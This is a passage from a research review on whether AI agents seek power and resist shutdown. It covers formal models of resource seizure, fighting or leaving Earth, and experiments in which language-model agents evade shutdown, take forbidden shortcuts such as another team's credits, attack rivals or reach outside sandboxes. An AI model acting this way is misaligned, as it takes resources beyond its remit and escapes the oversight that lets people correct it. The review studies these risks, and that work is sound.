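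If one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries expand the set in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that option and would give something up or take some risk to get it.

Tarsney uses this to defend survival as a convergent goal. A dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they count different goals. Gallow treats being dead and being alive but idle as different worlds, either of which an agent might prefer, while Tarsney treats them as leading to the same outcome.

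Tarsney's defence also assumes an environment in which staying on offers every outcome that shutdown does. The argument fails for the delivery robot because its copy starts work only if the caretaker switches the robot off. Shutdown can therefore get 28 parcels delivered, which the robot can't achieve by staying on and doing nothing.

In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options so that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. His proof compares two kinds of control, shown here for four possible outcomes. The numbers are the best expected utility each agent could obtain.

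| What the agent can do | Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Give one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent is easy to please and wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second is hard to please and wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which option a random agent will probably choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Both agents face the same environment, so the uncertainty comes from their goals.

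The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent could give any one of the four outcomes a 97% chance, leaving the others at 1% each. This power is worth 0.99 to the agent that is easy to please and 0.97 to the other. If a failed attempt to get it is worth 0 and the alternative is the second row of the table, the agent that is hard to please should try when its chance of success is above 52%, and the other agent only when its chance is above 84%. If the alternative is the first row, the agent that is easy to please should never try, because it is already sure of a good outcome.

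Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It would predict less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. An agent's chance of gaining such power depends on its environment, because it depends on everyone else's capabilities. Two agents with identical goals and abilities could therefore behave quite differently if only one had rivals able to stop it.

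### Agents with several goals

The usual argument that AI will resist shutdown considers one goal at a time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it for agents with several goals. Survival might serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so the agent may not pursue survival even when it would be useful. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals and how it weighs them.

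The delivery robot had reason to dodge the caretaker only if it could still deliver more parcels after the detour (*n* − *d*) than a replacement would (*c*). If it also values obeying the caretaker as much as *m* deliveries, the condition becomes

*n* − *d* − *m* > *c*.

If a detour means five fewer deliveries and there is no replacement, a robot with *m* = 40 gives way when it has 30 parcels left, because 25 is less than 40. With 300 deliverable parcels left, the same robot dodges, because 295 is more than 40. A second goal therefore protects people only when the agent has little enough to gain by overriding it, unless the agent always puts that goal first. In his earlier paper, Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve so much of some goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Whether that happens depends partly on how much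 the agent can achieve in its environment.

A request to shut down can also change what an agent wants to do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request might have a similar effect on an AI system that cares about people's wishes.

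A request is also evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 25 more parcels, and an accident would be as bad for it as losing 500. If it thinks carrying on has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the expected loss is five parcels, so it should continue. If the caretaker's request raises its estimate to 10%, the expected loss is 50, so it should stop. The request is part of the environment, but it changes the decision in this way only if the agent cares about accidents and thinks the caretaker may know something it doesn't.

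Thorstad argues that anyone who expects AI systems to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning needs to show that they will care very little about people. He doesn't think imperfect training is enough to show this. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, and he expects AI systems to apply what they have learned to new situations in a similar way. He also reports that GPT-4o said no when he asked whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, and a chance to take control of the world would differ from anything in training far more than an albino snake differs from other snakes.

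Developers might instead train agents not to pursue survival even where it would help them. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid and to have no preference between longer and shorter games. In one game, which lasts two steps, the agent can press a button to add three more. Standard agents often learn to press the button so that they can collect both coins, while agents trained with the new method choose at random between the short game and the long one. The method changes the agent's goals but not its environment, so the extra time is still as useful. Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse. The loss is larger when a longer game would let them collect more coins, so the safeguard reduces performance most in environments where survival is most useful.

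## How other agents in the environment change the incentives

In most of the models so far, only one agent makes choices. For example, the caretaker comes to switch off the delivery robot at noon regardless of what the robot has been doing. Real people and other machines respond to what an agent does. They can fight back, trade with it, block it, or shut it down early because they expect trouble. Any of these responses can change whether the agent benefits from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

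### Taking resources from a place the agent does not care about

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already modeled resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides a universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Resources are anything that makes new actions possible, including technology. The agent knows exactly what every action will do. It scores each region by its final state and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

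Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, scoring all of that region's states equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions there that returns everything the agent puts in and yields something extra. For example, solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without using the region, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is because more resources never reduce the agent's options, and nothing that happens to the region can lower the agent's score.

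The result also covers agents that care a limited amount about the region. If an agent's scores for the region's best and worst states differ by Δ*u*, it still takes the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ*u*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others.

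Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 1, 0, 0. The only other region has four 0s, and the agent gets a point for each one it turns into a 1. Without touching the people's region, it can burn two of these bits to flip the other two, and score 2. If it gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four bits there and scores 4. If each 1 in the people's region is worth 0.6 points, it spares the two 1s but burns the two 0s, along with one bit from the other region, and scores 4.2. If each 1 is worth less than 0.5 points, it burns all four of the people's bits. So even an agent that gives the people's region some weight still changes it.

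### When taking is costly

In this model, the agent leaves a region alone if it cares enough about the region's present state, or if taking the region's resources would use up more than the agent gained. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would ignore people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could collect the plentiful energy elsewhere and the Earth's as well. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules.

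Their reply assumes that the agent has equipment to spare, because the theorem applies only if the agent can start exploiting the region with resources that its plans for other regions leave idle. An agent with a single mining machine and a richer site in the asteroid belt has no reason to send the machine to Earth. But if the machine can build copies of itself, the agent will eventually have machines to spare, so abundance elsewhere may only delay it from taking Earth's resources.

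Trade is another way of getting resources. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent machines would have to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade as long as trade gets it more than force would, but they expect trade to be the better option only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

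Suppose a region holds 100 units of energy and its inhabitants would sell an agent 30 of them at a negligible price. Seizing everything is better for the agent if the fight uses less than 70 units. If the inhabitants could defeat half of all attacks, the expected haul would be only 50 units, and seizing would be better only if the fight used less than 20. If they could produce and sell another 30 units every year, four years of trade would bring in more than a single seizure, even if the fight used no energy. Both resistance and repeated trade can therefore protect people from an agent that doesn't care about them.

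According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Gallow thinks disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Whether it lost those options would depend on whether it could replace what people do.

None of this resistance or trade follows from the model itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent has some way to predict what those agents will do. They name competition between similarly powerful agents as a problem for future work.

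### Thorstad's criticism of the model

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems plausible but unsurprising. He argues that we already knew a machine indifferent to people might treat them badly. The theorem about agents that do care shows that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another, which most of us accept is sometimes right. A catastrophe would require an agent that judged it worthwhile to take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares have not shown that this is likely.

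He also points out that designers choose the weights. If they gave the people's region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. In the eight-bit example, the agent would burn bits from the other region to turn the people's 0s into 1s.

That is good for people only if they want 1s. A high weight makes the agent work harder on their region, but towards its own idea of a good state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that idea to differ from ours because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad objects that they assert this without arguing for it in detail. He is right that the theorems don't establish it, so the case for danger needs a separate argument about how well designers can specify a goal.

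Thorstad also suggests some simple safeguards. One is to multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 8, and stripping the Earth is worth 1,000 but has only a 1% chance of being judged not catastrophic. Stripping the Earth is then worth 10, which is still more than the harmless plan. He also suggests squaring the probability, which reduces the value to 0.1, but a high enough initial value would overcome that too. Ruling out any act whose probability is below some minimum, as he also proposes, avoids this problem if the agent estimates people's judgements accurately.

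These objections mostly concern the agent's goals. The model's main weakness as an account of the environment is that the people in it are passive. They live among resources the agent wants, but they don't guard them, bargain over them or have plans the agent could disrupt.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, studied two agents with their own goals, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The agents move in a maze, a 7 × 7 grid with 31 open cells. Either agent can be in any open cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Each joint state has a random reward between 0 and 1 for the human and another, drawn independently, for the AI, so the two agents' goals are unrelated.

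The human learns the best way to act for each of many such goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then hold the human's behaviour fixed and let the AI learn its best response. They justify this by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that our behaviour would seem not to change.

A version of POWER measures how useful a joint state is to each agent. The AI's POWER is the reward it can expect from that state, averaged over many goals, when it responds as well as possible to the human's fixed behaviour. The human's POWER is the average reward that this behaviour earns from the same state once the AI has adapted to it.

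Although the goals were unrelated, states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. With a discount rate of 0.1, which makes both agents very short-sighted, the correlation between their POWER values was −0.54. For example, the human's POWER in one cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

This happens because each reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, it changes the rewards the human can reach. The more options the AI has, the better it can steer the pair towards joint states that suit its own goal, which suit the human only by chance.

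The way Harris and Suo sampled the rewards therefore made some conflict likely. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. As with the robot that pressed buttons, the result depends on which goals we include.

Harris and Suo then changed one rule of the maze's physics. The agents could no longer occupy the same cell, so one agent could now block a corridor.

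| Planning horizon | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount rate 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount rate 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each now lost options when the other was next to it, so both did better by staying apart. In the earlier example, the AI in the corridor was right beside the human, and the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 because the human could no longer move in the AI's direction.

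For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's relatively low, when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to shut it in. Blocking the corridor benefits the AI only after a few steps, and Harris and Suo saw signs of this benefit appear fairly suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

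Looking further ahead was therefore associated with less conflict under one set of physical rules and made no difference under the other. The correlations measure only how consistently the agents' interests diverge, not how much either has at stake. In the example, the AI's move from a corridor to a junction reduced the human's POWER by only 0.027. An agent might not compete over such a small difference if competing had a downside.

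Harris and Suo also tried a grid of nine cells, where the correlation for unrelated goals was about −0.5. They then made the two agents' goals identical in some of the trials. On average, the conflict disappeared when the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2, so in this small world the goals had to be somewhat alike for the agents to avoid conflict.

The researchers describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, chosen from hundreds of experiments, and say a systematic study is still needed. They also suggest trying more realistic goals, since real rewards are often sparse. The AI dominates the human in every case because the human never learns to stay out of the dead end. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a much stronger agent could gain by blocking people than of how evenly matched rivals would behave.

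### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested many more environments, using 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. In each, an AI assistant learned to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. They measured the bystander's control by its empowerment, which is how much information its next three actions give about the resulting state. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

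One kind of assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and another to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often each kind disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
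| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

As in the maze, an agent didn't need a hostile objective to get in someone's way. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to reach that corner. Leaving it there counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

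But in several conditions most bystanders lost nothing, so the results don't support the idea that unrelated goals lead to conflict by default. Each row of the table compares both kinds of assistant on the same 100 layouts, so the difference between 27% and 96% must come from the assistants' objectives rather than the environment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant's objective assumed that the bystander would move randomly, so it had less reason to intervene.

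More ability sometimes led to less harm. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it could move only adjacent ones, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. They looked at 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. The bystander never adapts to the assistant in these experiments, a weakness they share with the maze.

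There is less evidence about trade. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) let 16 language-model agents gather food, trade or attack one another, and varied how much food each needed per turn. The agents made 11 or 12 trades in the easiest games, 29 when food needs were moderate and 8 when they were highest. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation most. But the hardest game lasted 20 turns instead of 60 because the agents starved, so they traded about twice as often per turn as in the easiest games. Most settings had a single run, so the peak could be due to chance. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also reports both cooperation and conflict, depending on the pressures in the environment.

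### Fighting, complying or leaving

People can also respond to an AI by switching it off before it causes trouble. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that doesn't care about people would do better to fight than to live with this risk. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step. As long as it complies, people shut it down with probability *p* per step. Fighting costs it *C* units and that step's reward, always succeeds, and removes the risk permanently. With a discount rate of *γ*, fighting pays if

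*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

The first term on the right is the value of being safe from the next step onwards, and the second is the value of complying. With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 1%, these are 99 and 50.25, so the AI should fight if it would lose less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward by doing so. With *γ* = 0.9 and *p* = 10%, the limit is about 3.7 steps' worth.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that fighting always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to permanent shutdown, the far-sighted AI would fight only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if it lost nothing else by fighting. If it also lost 20 units by fighting, the chance would have to be above about 71%.

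People's fear of a fight with an AI can make one more likely. Suppose the far-sighted AI would lose 60 units by fighting. It complies at first, because it would fight only if the loss were below 48.75 units. If worried people then raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 5% per step, complying becomes less valuable and this limit rises to about 82 units, so the AI now does better by fighting. Saklakov also argues that there can be no stable peace with an AI that would lose nothing by fighting, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first.

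In these calculations, the AI can only fight or comply. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes that it could also leave. Machines don't need air or farmland, so an AI might gradually build its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars, and move out of people's reach without defeating them. In the meantime, it would depend on Earth for precision parts and factories. A fight could cut off its access to them, which gives the AI a reason to cooperate.

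Potapov gives no calculations, but we can use Saklakov's model to estimate the effect roughly. Suppose the far-sighted AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step for 20 steps, after which it is out of reach and earns the same reward as before. Complying is then worth about 83.5 units instead of 50.25, and fighting is better only if the AI loses less than about 15.5 units in the conflict. If leaving takes 100 steps, the limit is about 42, close to the original 48.75. An exit therefore greatly reduces the incentive to fight only if the AI can leave fairly soon. Potapov expects an independent machine industry to take several decades or as long as a century to develop.

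People might also see preparations to leave as a threat and shut the AI down before it leaves. Potapov accepts that people may be unable to promise lasting cooperation, and that an AI may be unable to prove it won't turn on them later. The proposal works best if both sides expect cooperation to continue.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to Tipler applies here as well. An AI that moved off Earth would no longer risk being switched off, but it could still take the Earth's energy and materials. Potapov expects these to matter less to an AI with its own supplies. But such an AI would also have less to lose from a fight, because people could no longer cut off its supply of parts. It would leave the Earth alone only if coming back for the resources took too much effort, or if it had some concern for the people living there.

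## What experiments with language-model agents show

Unlike the agents in the mazes and grids, language-model agents do not have goals that researchers wrote down as numbers. Each is a neural network that developers trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, and connected to tools such as a command line. Nobody can calculate what such an agent ought to do, so researchers put it in a situation and watch. They usually want to know its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. They can change the environment, the model or the stage of training, and see how much the behaviour changes.

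### Blocked routes, useful shortcuts and high stakes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the broadest test of the environment's effect. Ten models were each given seven office tasks on simulated computers. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on a budget that was about to run out. In another, it had to finish analyses before its machine was due to be retired. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the shutdown schedule. Some of the shortcuts are standard examples of resource acquisition or self-preservation, and others are ordinary rule-breaking included for comparison. A program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the main results don't depend on how the agent explained itself.

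Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The adjusted count of shortcuts was 86, or 5.1% of runs. The table gives the count for each condition, calculated from that total and the reported differences between conditions.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
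| Agent's activity monitored | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical, with the agent's existence at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. But in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, the agent didn't take the shortcut. An agent with no goal except finishing the task would have taken it whenever possible, so the rules had a considerable influence on the agent's behavior in most of these runs.

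The two conditions that permitted the shortcut are the clearest test of whether usefulness matters, because the rules were the same in both. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, which suggests that they choose a means partly because it is useful. The 17 cases don't show disobedience, since the shortcut was allowed.

Raising the stakes may have made no difference because agents had little to gain from a shortcut while the official route was open. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100 to an agent and breaking a rule is as bad as losing 20. With the official route open, agents finished 98.9% of their tasks, so a shortcut could add only about one percentage point to the chance of success, which is worth about 1. Even if finishing were worth 1,000, the shortcut would add only about 11, and the agent should still follow the rule. If the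 official route is blocked, the shortcut may be worth the full 100. If this explanation is right, high stakes should matter mainly when the route is blocked, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't test that combination. The monitoring result has a similar weakness, because agents so rarely took the shortcut in the baseline condition that monitoring had little to deter.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeated the blocked condition with two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles instead of breaking rules, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck. The third change altered the environment by adding another acceptable way to finish, and 14 of the 18 runs ended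 with such a report.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the agents' records for the 86 cases with the help of other AI models, and confirmed 83 as shortcuts meant to complete the task. In 78 of these, the agent linked the shortcut to its task, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. In one blocked run, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user's interests.

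### Scarcity and danger

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami studied survival directly in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. Their agents live on a grid, use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can gather food, share energy, reproduce or kill another agent to take its energy. The instructions describe these rules but give the agents no goal.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with enough energy for 20 idle turns and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The evidence that scarcity caused the attacks is weaker than it looks. Scarcity was not the only difference, because the comparison with plentiful food comes from a separate simulation with up to 60 agents. The rates are also all multiples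 of one sixth, so each model probably had only a few trials.

Masumori and Ikegami also added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told it was in a game. Another explanation is that the sentence changed which character the model was playing. The simulated environment had the same rules in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

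In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, four models complied in only a third of trials, but three others always did. Even the models that always complied advanced only about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so crossing the poison may often have failed to get them to the treasure. The refusals therefore don't necessarily show that models chose survival over the task, because an agent that expected to die on the way had little reason to set off, whether or not it valued its life.

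Where food was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving once they had enough energy, much like Schoener's time minimisers, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring. The food supply was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

The agents in this study had no final goal that survival could serve, so it is an awkward test of Bostrom's thesis. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing. That explanation traces the habits to the models' training, although the agents' environment may determine when the habits appear.

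### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

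In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team tried to find out why models do this. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times on each version of a similar set-up and counted anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as non-compliance.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
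| Same, but the instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, but the instructions say that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same clear instructions, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or look at the relevant files, so the first figure doesn't mean that it sabotaged 93% of shutdowns. The researchers conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that this set-up is too confusing to be good evidence of a wish to survive. When given the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied fully. Palisade's own clarifications worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them, so the result depends heavily on wording.

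The last row of the table is the most useful for judging how much the environment matters. The researchers kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the maths task, where it no longer interfered with the work. Compliance rose from 7% to 100%. A built-in wish to survive should have reduced compliance after the task as well as during it.

In the discussion that followed, one of the Google DeepMind researchers called this narrow instrumental convergence, because being shut down would prevent the agent from completing the task the user had just set. He distinguished it from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task, for which he saw no additional evidence. A critic replied that the worry is entirely about the narrow kind, because an agent that works out for each new task that it should stay on will end up resisting shutdown on most of them. The critic is right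 about Bostrom's thesis, which requires no survival instinct. But the distinction matters for engineers, because an agent that gets its goals from instructions may also accept a limit from instructions.

Thorstad adds that the maths problems involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that resistance after clear instructions came mostly from one model. He thinks the results show a need to state and explain shutdown requests clearly, but provide little evidence about what an agent would do if its actions threatened a catastrophe.

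### Different models in the same environment

Models can behave very differently in identical surroundings. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 57 of 336 runs (17.0%), accounting for 66.3% of all shortcut cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The gap of 14.8 percentage points is about as large as the effect of blocking the official route, but it is uncertain because the experiment covered only seven tasks and ten models. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated a plausible range of about 3 to 28 points.

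A score of zero also doesn't show that a model would never take the shortcut. GPT-5.5 attempted only 21 runs with the official route blocked. If these runs were independent, a model that takes the shortcut 13% of the time would still have a 5% chance of never taking it in 21 runs.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) estimates how often seven models seek power when they don't need it. Each model worked as a system administrator through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. An AI judge looked for actions beyond what the task required, such as gaining extra access or hiding what the model had done. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the models' estimated rates ranged from 0% to 5.56%, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's exceeded 1.6%. The correction assumes that the judge missed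 nothing in the other 2,749 tasks, although people checked only a sample of them.

One condition threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The threat didn't increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1% of tasks with the threat and 2% without it. But Claude Opus 4.6 did go back more often to fix tasks it had failed, and openly said it was trying to get above 70%. Passing more tests was the most direct way to avoid termination, so a model that wanted to keep running had little reason to seek power. A low rate of power-seeking may therefore mean that a model has no wish to survive, or that it had a better way to survive in that environment.

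Azarm and colleagues also found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took the model 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This fits the finding that agents turn to shortcuts when the official route fails. But a longer task also gives a model more chances to do something the judge will flag.

Anthropic compared several of its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments meant to limit what an agent can reach). In each test, the agent gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of tests, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models.

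These figures count only cases where the model used outside resources without reasonable authorisation. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. So they still looked for outside help but rarely misused it. Anthropic isn't sure why they improved, though training on examples of respecting boundaries may have contributed. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the models were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and when to stop and report a problem.

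The tests were designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The rate is much lower in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 bypassed safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company, and did so to complete the user's task. The model probably had nothing to gain from a bypass in most of those responses, so the two rates measure different things.

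### One model at different stages of training

Testing a model at several points in its training can show when a difference arose, which comparing finished models can't. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through 16 saved versions. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving problems, such as maths and coding tasks, whose results a program can check. At every stage, the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

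The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on paired answers. During reinforcement learning it rose to a peak of 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 22.4% by step 800 and 11.8% in the final version. Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly chance, because the neighbouring versions had rates of 34.2% and 38.2%, and a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 points.

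The overall decline is better supported. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and only 3 started. If prompts were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The researchers also found that the menacing tone of some prompts didn't explain the pattern. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

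A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of answers from the final version but only 55% at the peak, little better than chance. The limit on response length could also have affected the trend, if later versions reasoned for longer and were cut off before reaching a conclusion. The test also measures what a model writes about a situation rather than how it acts in one.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always makes a model reason in this way. The training rewarded correct answers to short problems, for which extra resources and survival are of little use, so the result doesn't test Turner and Tadepalli's suggestion that more capable agents will seek power more often. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour instead of creating an open-ended pressure to seek power.

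### Comparing the three influences

The environment, the model and the stage of training can each change the results by a large amount.

| What changed | Source | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the official route was open | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Whether a permitted shortcut was useful | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| Model: eight others or two Gemini models | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | 2.2% | 17.0% |
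| Model: newest Claude models or Mythos 5 | Loupia | 0.6% | 25.8% |
| Training stage of OLMo-3 | Alparslan and colleagues | 11.8% | 46.1% |

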